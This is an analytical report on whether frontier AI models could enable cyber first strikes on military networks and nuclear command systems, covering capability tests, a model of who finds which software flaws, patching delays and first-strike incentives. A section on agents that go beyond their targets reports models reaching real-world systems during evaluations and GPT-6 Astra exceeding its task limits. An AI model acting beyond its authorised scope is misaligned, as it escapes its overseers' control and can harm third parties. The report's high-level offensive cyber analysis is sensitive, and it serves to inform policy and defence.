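A campaign against a military network involves far more work than a 12-hour task. If the horizon were 12 hours and kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would reach 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, in about two and a half years. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that AI could become able to automate months-long campaigns within years. It appeared in March, before any of the results in the table, so its estimate may now be too slow.

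AI may help an attacker work faster, but it doesn't shorten the part of a campaign spent waiting for other people. An attacker may have to wait for a technician to carry an update into an isolated site, or for an administrator to log in.

### The test on classified American systems

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that the AI model Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He cited General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command, as his source.

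Twelve days later, an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, reported in WGAU's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic had tested the model with American intelligence agencies through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding flaws in critical software. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the test as a red-team exercise, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses, and not a breach by outsiders.

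Finding a flaw is very different from breaking in, so the two accounts can't both be complete. The official may have played down an embarrassing result, but Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, in a single sentence at a hearing on another subject. The official's version is safer to rely on, partly because it is more specific.

Even if Warner was right, the result would not show that a foreign state could do the same. Classified networks are usually isolated from the internet, so the testers probably had to give the model access that an outsider would first have to gain. "Classified systems" could also mean networks for documents and messages, with no link to a weapon. The claim would still be alarming, because it would mean these networks relied heavily on isolation and had weak internal security, so an enemy already inside one could do a great deal with a model like Mythos.

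### Finding flaws and writing exploits

AI has sped up finding flaws more clearly than any other stage of an attack. Logan Graham of Anthropic said Glasswing's partners had found many thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, sometimes twice as many as they normally find in a year. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, found that Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when it could read the source code. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports both findings.

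The models can now often turn a flaw into a working exploit too. Irregular's scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports the rating.

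Most of this doesn't require new kinds of attack. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the danger comes from flaws "tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find and exploit on a previously unimaginable scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Armed forces patch slowly, so they have many such flaws. AI helps an attacker most where a weapon uses commercial products, such as the routers and servers that American officials call aim points, and less where the attacker can't get hold of the software.

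### Moving through networks and attacking many at once

The ranges show that models can move through an ordinary network and work out the next step when something fails. There is also evidence that they can cross into the machines that control physical equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests of AI models by Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. In one case they went from the edge of the network to the control system in just over 16 minutes.

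The hackers who cut power in Kyiv in 2016 sent some useless commands even after long preparation. A model that learns an unfamiliar system while attacking it might need less preparation and make fewer such mistakes. But Booz Allen sells cyber services, and an attack is easier in a laboratory than on a power grid whose operators can switch to manual control.

AI may contribute most to a first strike by letting a state work on more targets at once. At $168 each, a thousand runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's would cost about $168,000 in model usage. Officials said Nitro Zeus, the American plan against Iran, involved thousands of people and tens of millions of dollars. The comparison is very rough, since Nitro Zeus's budget also covered intelligence, testing and years of upkeep. Still, a shortage of experts has always limited such operations, while the number of copies of a model is limited mainly by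 computing power. The NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing what attackers want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

A model with a perfect score in 12 runs may still be too unreliable for some plans. A model that succeeded 90 percent of the time would have a 28 percent chance of solving all 12. If it attacked each of the 20 air defence nodes in the earlier example once, it would have about a 12 percent chance of breaking into all of them. It could retry after a failure, but each failure gives the defender a chance to notice.

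The attacks may also fail together. If the same model runs all of them, its copies share the same weaknesses, and a defence that stops one attack may stop the rest. A human force whose teams use different methods is less exposed to this risk. A state could reduce the risk by using several different models.

In terms of Maschmeyer's trilemma, AI clearly improves speed and lets an attacker reach more targets, which is part of what he calls intensity. The evidence that AI improves control is much weaker. XBOW rated Mythos Preview excellent or good at detecting flaws but only "mediocre" at judging whether a command was safe to run. A planner who wants to disable a radar without cutting power to a hospital needs that kind of judgement.

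### Physical access, test equipment and confirming effects

No public test has shown a model getting into a network with no outside connection. The models on AISI's ranges all started with a connection to the target. Attacking an isolated command post still requires an insider, a compromised supplier or someone who can reach the equipment. AI could make the supplier route easier by finding flaws in suppliers' networks and software, but someone still has to deliver the compromised update to the post.

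Isolation also limits what AI can do after the code arrives. The most capable models need large numbers of data centre chips, so they can't run on a radar's computer. Attack code inside an isolated network would therefore have to follow prewritten instructions or rely on a much smaller model, and would lose much of the ability to experiment that made the Astra models so effective on Zero Energy.

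Getting test equipment is another obstacle. XBOW found that Mythos Preview performed worse without a live copy of the target than without the target's source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. Many other flaws appear only when several components run together in a particular configuration. A state that has stolen the software of Iran's Bavar-373 missile system could therefore learn a lot by having a model read it, but still lack a working system to test on, which would be more valuable. AI might help engineers build a simulation of the radar from stolen manuals and code, but they would have to guess wherever the documents were incomplete or out of date.

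Booz Allen's test doesn't remove this obstacle, because the company had the industrial equipment in its laboratory. The models learned quickly on machines they could interact with, but an attacker would need a copy of the target or would have to experiment on the enemy's own equipment.

AI hasn't solved the problem of confirming a cyberattack's effects either. It could help by comparing radar emissions, intercepted messages and satellite pictures faster than human analysts can. But even with better analysis, a commander can't always tell a crashed radar from one that its crew has switched off, and so would probably still want to fire a missile at each battery.

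These gaps matter least for a supporting attack on one connected system, where a human team can obtain the equipment and plan around the uncertainty. They matter more for paralysis, because the attacker has to deal with them at many sites at once. In a disarming strike, a single isolated network that the attacker couldn't enter or check might leave the enemy able to retaliate.

### What armed forces are buying

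The US Army wants AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions on their own, to do some of its hacking. Army Cyber Command is developing a platform called ECHOTRIBBLE, according to documents described in Biddle (2026), *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. One document, sent to potential contractors, describes tools "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and able to identify and neutralise targets. The programme is at an early stage, and the document describes what the Army wants more than what it has.

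The Army's other known agents work under closer supervision. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about a dozen people that trains agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. It has since planned a whole Cyber Protection Team (a unit that defends networks) made up of agents. The agents practise in a simulated network before working on the Army's real one, and humans check and retrain them between tasks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that it would gradually loosen the limits on them (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*).

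Cyber Command, which directs such operations for the whole American military, requested $5 million for an "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in the 2026 fiscal year and $138 million for 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). The increase is a poor measure of offensive ambition. The stated purpose in the budget documents is to process data, identify malicious activity and respond to threats faster than humans can, which sounds mostly like defence, and secret programmes may be funded elsewhere. The work is also scattered, and one official told Matishak that everyone in the command was doing their own "home brew" version.

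Outsiders know much less about what China's armed forces are buying, though Beijing is certainly paying attention. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June that AI could transform cyber operations within months, and that China's top intelligence official has expressed similar concerns. Such warnings reveal little about how far the PLA has got in using AI for its own attacks.

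### Agents that go beyond their targets

An agent may also attack something its operators didn't choose. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Gooding reports that independent testers also caught GPT-6 Astra going beyond the limits of its tasks, although OpenAI had praised the model for respecting them.

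David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving such systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". Eubank says that none of the Army's agents have strayed yet. But his agents have worked under close human checks on a network the Army owns and understands, whereas an agent attacking an enemy would be exploring a network its operators only partly knew.

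In a first strike, a mistake of this kind could spread the attack to a hospital, a neutral country or the attacker's own allies, as NotPetya did without any AI. A mistake in peacetime could also ruin the strike before it began. An agent that probed too many systems might reveal access that human hackers had kept for years, and the enemy would then search its other networks for the same intruder.

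Requiring human approval for each risky step would reduce the danger but slow the AI down. If GPT-6.2 Astra had needed permission 50 times during its fastest run, and each answer had taken ten minutes, the run would have lasted more than 13 hours instead of just over five. Inside an isolated network, the operators couldn't give permission because the code would have no way to contact them.

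## What AI adds to the defender, and how long a lead lasts

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software. A state with better AI would therefore have an advantage only until its enemy obtained a comparable model and fixed the flaws it found. On a military network, fixing the flaws is likely to take much longer than obtaining the model.

### A model of who finds which flaws

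Suppose the software on a military network contains N flaws. The attacker finds a share a of them, the defender finds a share d, and the defender fixes a share r of those it finds. If the two sides search independently, the number of flaws the attacker can still use is:

U = N · a · (1 − r · d)

If both sides find the same share, f, and the defender fixes everything it finds, this becomes N · f · (1 − f). The table gives the result for 1,000 flaws, including cases where the defender fixes less.

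| Share each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes half | Defender fixes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 | 475 |
| 80% | 160 | 480 | 736 |
| 95% | 48 | 499 | 860 |

Equal progress in AI helps the attacker first and the defender later. When each side finds only 2 percent of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the defender's repairs hardly affect the attacker. But once each side finds 95 percent, a defender that fixes every flaw it finds removes nearly all the flaws the attacker knows about.

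A defender that fixes only a tenth of what it finds never gets that later benefit. The attacker's stock peaks when f reaches 1/(2r), so if the defender fixes half or less of what it finds, the stock keeps growing until both sides have found everything.

Even 48 flaws may be too many, because an attacker often needs only one. If a single system has 20 flaws and the defender fixes all it finds, the attacker has a 33 percent chance of finding at least one usable flaw when each side finds 2 percent of the flaws. That chance rises to 99.7 percent when each side finds half, and is still 62 percent when each finds 95 percent. It falls back to 33 percent only when both sides find 98 percent.

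An attacker with a lead might have a model that finds 80 percent of the 1,000 flaws while the defender's finds 50 percent. Against a defender that fixes everything it finds, the attacker has 400 usable flaws, compared with 160 if both sides had the better model. Against a defender that fixes only a tenth of what it finds, the attacker has 760 instead of 736. The lead hardly matters in the second case because the attacker would have plenty of usable flaws without it.

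Two sides with similar models will probably find more of the same flaws than they would by searching independently. If their models find exactly the same flaws and the defender fixes them all, the attacker has none left to use. An attacker with a better model would keep only the 300 flaws that the defender's model missed. But the overlap helps little if the defender fixes few of the flaws it finds. If both models find the same 95 percent of flaws and the defender fixes a tenth of those, the attacker has 855 usable flaws, almost as many as the 860 in the table.

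Slow repair does even more harm when the network runs commercial software, because an attacker can study a published patch to learn what it fixes. Suppose the software has 1,000 flaws, and the attacker and the software's maker each independently find half of them. The maker patches all 500 it finds, but the armed forces install only a tenth of the patches. An attacker that learns from every patch can use 700 flaws, compared with 475 if it relied only on its own search.

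### The offence-defence balance

International relations scholars use the term offence-defence balance for the relative ease of attacking and defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed it in 1978 as a way to judge how likely conflict is, since states have more reason to attack when attacking is easy. A common rule of thumb is that an invader on land needs three times as many troops as the defender. Scholars have argued for decades about whether attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, though many people think they do.

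In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2021) used simple models of land invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws to study how the balance changes when both sides invest more. In both cases, growing investment favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. For example, a defending army leaves gaps along a border until it is large enough to guard all of it.

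The flaw model behaves the same way if the defender fixes every flaw it finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought their result might help explain uses of AI that mostly scale up what people already do, and searching code for flaws fits that description well. But finding flaws and fixing them are separate tasks, and AI may scale up one much faster than the other.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* is less definite. It lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might change each one. It concludes that the subject is too varied for a single answer. Many of the arguments have little to do with how many flaws each side finds. For example, defenders can design and monitor their own networks, and an attack takes time, which gives them a chance to notice it. But attackers choose when to strike, and defenders have more bureaucracy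 and must keep their systems working.

The flaw model leaves all of this out. It can suggest how a lead in finding flaws might grow or shrink, but not who would win.

### How fast defenders find and fix flaws

Some of the best public figures on finding and fixing flaws come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 2026, a month or so after the project began, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic wrote that software security used to be limited mainly by how quickly people could find flaws, and was now limited by how quickly they could check, report and patch them.

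Companies now repair their own software much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. By November, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin reported that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

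Open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, has done worse. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in such software, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, some without an outside review, and knew of 629 that the projects had fixed.

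That is about 12 percent, close to the tenth in the model. The figure may understate the repairs because some reports were recent, some may have been false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But a fix protects only the users who install it. In May, Anthropic said that some maintainers were asking it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

Critics doubt that the project has achieved much. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings that Anthropic had marked as fixed. Only 15 of them had been fixed since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 new findings. Months earlier, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s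 Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data".

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own figures and found the criticism partly justified and partly based on a misreading. Outsiders can measure only the open-source work, so the public count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The partners may therefore have fixed far more flaws than the count suggests.

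A military network probably includes office computers and routers from companies that now patch quickly, specialised programs that may contain open-source code whose maintainers are overwhelmed, and weapon software that no outside project can examine. Glasswing's patches for Linux protect Chinese users as well as American ones, so an American AI company is helping to fix some of the flaws that an American first strike might use. But Glasswing can't examine the code in a Chinese missile battery, so Chinese engineers would have to search it themselves.

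### The case that AI favours attackers

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as a working exploit or malware contacting its owner, and automated tools handle such signals well. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success. If nothing goes wrong after a firewall change, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop.

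Chismon also argues that defenders have to experiment on the systems they are protecting. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but a bad patch can cut off an organisation's remote access and cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each change and answer for it, which slows the defence. Martin reports that Chismon called this "an inconvenient truth".

Chismon's second argument probably applies even more strongly to armed forces. An automated repair that took a radar offline during an alert would have the same effect as a successful attack. Even ordinary repairs can cause trouble in large numbers. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that in November 2026 American policymakers were concerned about outages that appeared to come partly from widespread patching of AI-discovered flaws.

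Attackers took longer than software companies to make visible use of the new models. By September, companies had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software built for security testing, which lets a model carry out an attack step by step, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

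The hackers needed little skill. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the hacker chose the target and asked an AI model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw.

But these attacks are weak evidence about military networks, where an attacker preparing a first strike needs to get past better defences without being noticed. None of the weaknesses was new, and organisations could have prevented nearly all of the attacks with ordinary good practice. The attacks were also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

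### The case that defenders gain in the end

The NCSC's 2026 annual review predicted that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their networks, can monitor and change them, and can define acceptable behaviour on them. It added that defenders would have to invest to benefit. Britain has put £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that will begin by detecting and blocking attacks.

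Defenders can also use up the supply of old flaws. Once a software maker fixes a flaw and its customers install the update, nobody can exploit that flaw on the updated systems again. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to let developers catch flaws before releasing software, so the supply of new ones should shrink too. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, is among those who compare the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous.

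Chismon and his agency don't really contradict each other, since he was describing what defenders can do now and the review was describing what they could achieve with investment. Defenders' long-term prospects may even be better on some military networks than on office networks. A fire-control network carries a fairly narrow range of messages, so unusual behaviour might be easier to detect with a model monitoring it. But a war may start before defenders make these gains, and equipment that stays in service for decades will be late to benefit.

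### How far behind other models are

A state without a leading AI company can still use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These suit military defenders, who can run them on their own computers without sending secret code to a foreign company. A determined defender therefore need not be much further behind the best closed models than open models are.

In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on its cyber ranges and on 70 short tasks covering particular hacking skills.

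| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones range | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI trusts the range results less because it has only a few ranges. Those results may still be more relevant to a first strike, which requires a long chain of steps. The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

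AISI warned that the gap might not stay this small, because its results didn't show whether open models would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between about August and November 2026. The rise in attacks that the NCSC noticed began in September, which is consistent with open models being the cause, but better attack software and resold access to closed models could explain the rise just as well.

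A government might have a longer lead than AISI's figures suggest. AISI compared release dates, but a company may use a model privately for months before releasing it, and may give its own government early access. A large lead in computing power would also help, because a state could run many more copies of its model than a rival with an equally good one. But a rival's own companies might have unreleased models, and its spies might steal one. A lead of several months is plausible on the public evidence, but nobody outside the governments and companies involved can measure it.

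### Why weapon systems are slow to repair

The best official evidence on cybersecurity flaws in weapon systems comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. Its 2018 report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, reviewed tests that the Defense Department carried out between 2012 and 2017. In nearly all the systems under development, testers routinely found flaws that could affect the weapon's mission. In one case, a team of two took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it.

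Finding flaws didn't mean anyone fixed them. One test report showed that the people responsible for a system had corrected only one of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment. They said they had identified a solution but for some reason hadn't put it in place. One case can't establish a typical rate, but this one is worse than the tenth in the model.

The GAO also found that one programme was supposed to apply patches within 21 days of their release, but fully testing a patch could take months because the weapon was so complex. Even a tested patch might have to wait, because some deployed systems must return to particular sites in the United States before they can be modified.

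Commercial companies avoid much of this. Mozilla controls Firefox's code, can test a change on ordinary computers and can send it to users over the internet. An army may not own the code in its missile system, so it may need a new contract before the manufacturer will change anything. Batteries may also have different hardware, so engineers have to test the same patch several times. Mistakes are more dangerous than in a browser, because a missile battery that fails to recognise a friendly aircraft after an update can shoot it down and kill the crew.

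AI should help with some of this work. It can read old code, suggest a repair and write tests for it, and engineers can try the repair in a simulation. But AI can't bring a ship back to port, and commanders will probably still insist on testing with real equipment. The Pentagon has had years to improve since the GAO's tests, which covered weapons still under development, not those already in use. But the reasons for delay still apply, and there is no public evidence that work on weapon software has sped up nearly as much as work on Firefox.

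Armed forces can sometimes block access to a flaw without repairing it. They might disconnect the affected machine, turn off a feature it doesn't need, or limit which computers can send it commands. These measures can be quick, but they may remove a connection that crews need in combat.

### How long the window stays open

An attacker can use a flaw for roughly as long as the defender takes to find and repair it. Suppose the attacker's model finds a flaw today and the defender gets an equally good model in six months. If the defender finds the flaw as soon as it has the model and repairs it in a month, the attacker has seven months. If the repair takes two years, the attacker has 30 months. Halving the attacker's lead to three months cuts the seven months to four, but the 30 months only to 27.

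A state therefore doesn't need a large lead in AI to exploit weapon systems that are slow to repair. Its enemy can do the same, because both sides have old equipment. A lead matters more against well-maintained systems, but the attacker has less time to use it.

Seven months may not be enough to turn a flaw into a working attack, even with AI doing much of the work. But an attacker can use a temporary lead to gain access that lasts after the flaw is fixed. A defender that catches up in AI would therefore need to patch its networks and also search them for intruders.

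The flaw model can also show when a shortage of usable flaws would hinder an attack on many systems. In the earlier example of 20 air defence nodes, each node might run different software with 20 flaws. If each side finds half of the flaws and the defender fixes all it finds, the attacker has about a 94 percent chance of having a usable flaw for every node. If each side finds 95 percent, the chance drops to less than one in 10,000. If the defender fixes only a tenth of the flaws it finds, the chance is almost 100 percent in both cases.

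Against a defender that repairs flaws slowly, even an attacker planning to disable every node probably wouldn't run out of flaws to use. But a few months' lead in finding flaws would help the attacker much less with the rest of the attack, such as reaching isolated systems. If the defender repairs them quickly, the attacker might still find a flaw in one useful radar or router, which could be enough to support a single strike.

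## Retaliation, nuclear command and the incentive to strike first

To disarm a nuclear state, a cyber strike would have to stop even the weapons whose crews have lost contact with their capital. Nuclear states have planned for that loss of contact since the 1950s, because they expected nuclear explosions to destroy their headquarters and telephone lines. Much of that preparation also protects against cyberattacks.

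### Firing without word from the capital

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to disarm. A submarine on patrol hides in the open ocean and listens for messages but rarely sends any, so an attacker can't easily find it or connect to its computers. Hackers might silence the transmitters on shore, but the crew's response would then depend on the instructions it already has.

British missile submarines carry written orders in case an attack destroys the government. Each new prime minister writes four identical "letters of last resort", one for each submarine, and the crew keeps the letter in a safe. A commander who concludes that the government has been destroyed opens the letter and follows it. The navy destroys the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, but the options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, joining an ally's forces and leaving the choice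 to the commander. The crew doesn't need a code from London to fire, so an attacker who silenced every British transmitter would not prevent retaliation and might even cause it.

American submarine crews reportedly need a code from outside the submarine to fire, so cutting off their communications could in principle prevent a launch. For this reason, the United States keeps several ways of reaching them, including a fleet of aircraft that trail long wire antennas and transmit at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater. An attacker would have to disable these aircraft as well as the stations on land.

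Leaders can also give commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, a practice strategists call predelegation. President Dwight Eisenhower did this in the 1950s, partly in case an attack cut commanders off from Washington. Predelegation makes hacking a headquarters less useful. But it also lets more people start a nuclear war, and one of them might think the capital has been destroyed when a network has only been hacked.

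The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. It would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether the military high command was still in contact. If it detected explosions and the high command was silent, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. Accounts differ on how much choice the crew had. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. If these descriptions are right, cutting off Moscow would not stop Perimeter from working, but a cyber attack alone should not set it off, because there would be no nuclear explosions to detect.

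North Korea passed a law in 2022 that orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. Nobody outside the country knows whether its forces could carry out such a strike. The law may be a bluff, but it is meant to deter anyone who hopes to win by disabling the leadership.

### Weaknesses in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn leaders of an attack, help them make decisions, and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Gartzke and Lindsay collected declassified evidence of flaws in these systems. In 1979, a US Air Force task group called American warning and communications systems "fragile". Two years later, a Pentagon report found that the United States could not be sure its leaders would survive a surprise attack and stay in contact with their forces. Later improvements added backups, but a government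 audit in 2015 still found known deficiencies.

The American warning centre has also received false reports of missile launches from faulty computer parts, loose circuits and a training tape mistakenly loaded into the live system. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that if such false alarms can happen by accident, an attacker could in principle cause them. They add that staff caught the mistakes, and that turning a possible fault into a usable weapon would require formidable intelligence and planning. Lindsay (2019) later wrote that the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and secretly controlling it "cannot be overstated".

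The United States probably planned such an attack during the Cold War. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents on a secret American programme called CANOPY WING. It reportedly included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack to make a counterattack impossible, and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. The programme also included precision weapons to destroy command bunkers. Gartzke and Lindsay think the planners must have intended a strike on Soviet nuclear forces to follow, since the Soviet Union would otherwise have restored its communications and expected another attack.

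These documents are good evidence that a nuclear power wanted to disable its rival's NC3, but not that it could have done so. The known flaws mostly concern false alarms and lost connections. Such flaws might delay retaliation or confuse the people ordering it, but preventing retaliation everywhere would be far harder.

### "Left of launch" in North Korea

American officials call stopping a missile before it takes off "left of launch", because it happens to the left of the launch on a timeline. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that three years earlier President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. The newspaper noted that the Musudan, a missile that could reach Guam, had failed in 88 percent of its tests.

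That figure corresponds to seven failures in eight tests. But the Musudan was a new design that North Korea had rushed into testing, so many of the failures may have had ordinary causes. If each missile had a 70 percent chance of failing without American sabotage, eight tests would produce seven or more failures about a quarter of the time. The reporters could not tell how many failures sabotage had caused.

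North Korea then turned to other designs. It successfully tested two types of intercontinental missile in 2017 and has since built solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch with less preparation. If sabotage contributed to the Musudan's failures, it delayed one missile and may have encouraged North Korea to replace it.

Even an 88 percent success rate would be far too low for a disarming strike. If sabotage had an independent 88 percent chance of stopping each missile, an enemy firing ten would have a 72 percent chance of launching at least one. The attempts also involved test flights, which North Korea could repeat after studying what went wrong. To stop a wartime launch, an attacker would have to sabotage the missiles beforehand, and they might come from different factories and never connect to a network.

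### Could AI make disarmament possible?

The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with an enormous economic and military lead from AI could not reliably carry out a splendid first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection, 2025). The operation would be extremely complex, and the attacker could never test it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep networks disconnected or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Most of these measures are cheap compared with the attack they would defeat.

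The blogger pimpale argues the opposite in detail in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* In the post's mid-2030s scenario, AI has made military research and production much faster and cheaper. The leading state strikes without warning in peacetime, while Russian or Chinese mobile missiles are still in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. Satellites and other sensors help find the submarines. Missiles fired from close to the coast arrive in under ten minutes, but the victim's leaders need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. Thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in orbit shoot down any surviving missiles the victim launches.

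Cyber attacks play only a minor part in this plan, as one of several ways to slow the victim's decision. The plan depends on finding submarines and shooting down missiles, so it offers little support for the idea that hacking alone could disarm anyone. Existing defences also fall far short of what it requires. The post puts the American force at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. If one surviving submarine launched 20 warheads and the United States spread all 44 interceptors among them, it would have about a 2 percent chance of stopping them all.

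AI could change that, but the attacker would still need to build and launch the interceptors. The post estimates that this would take two to five years once a state had a large enough lead in AI. It suggests disguising the orbiting interceptors, for example as data centres, because a rival that recognised them could build more missiles or put more submarines to sea. Fearon's case is stronger for at least the next few years, because the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive and has several ways to protect them.

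### When a state fears being hit first

A state may strike first without expecting to disarm its enemy, if it thinks waiting would be worse. Let W be the value of continued peace, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first. If the chance that the enemy will attack is p, the expected value of waiting is:

(1 − p) · W + p · S

The state does better by striking if F is higher than this, which happens when:

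p > (W − F) / (W − S)

Suppose that, for a state, peace is worth 0, striking first −20 and being struck first −100. The threshold is 20/100, so the state should strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 20 percent. If a better cyber attack raises the value of striking first from −20 to −5, the threshold falls to 5 percent.

| Situation | F | S | Chance of attack above which striking pays |
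|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −20 | −100 | 20% |
| Better cyber attack | −5 | −100 | 5% |
| Worse losses if struck first | −20 | −200 | 10% |
| Both changes | −5 | −200 | 2.5% |
| Better cyber attack, with a 2% risk of nuclear retaliation worth −1,000 | −24.9 | −100 | 25% |

In the last row, a 2 percent chance that a first strike will bring nuclear retaliation cancels the attacker's entire gain from the better cyber attack. Better hacking therefore makes a first strike more tempting mainly against states without nuclear weapons, or in a war that leaders are confident will stay conventional.

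Two states can also increase each other's fear of attack. If each has a threshold of 5 percent for striking first, an incident that raises one state's estimate of the risk of attack to 6 percent gives it a reason to strike. The other may realise this and raise its own estimate much further. With thresholds of 20 percent, both could wait out the same incident.

The inequality treats F as known, but a leader has to guess whether the cyber attack will work. Suppose a first strike costs 5 if it works and 60 if it fails. A leader who is 95 percent sure of success has a threshold of about 8 percent. If the true chance of success is only 50 percent, the threshold should be about 33 percent, which is higher than the 20 percent that applied without a cyber attack. An overconfident leader might start a war that an accurate estimate would have prevented.

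A government usually also has options other than striking or doing nothing, such as dispersing its forces, raising their alert level or negotiating. Some of these steps reduce the damage from being struck first, but they may look like preparations for an attack.

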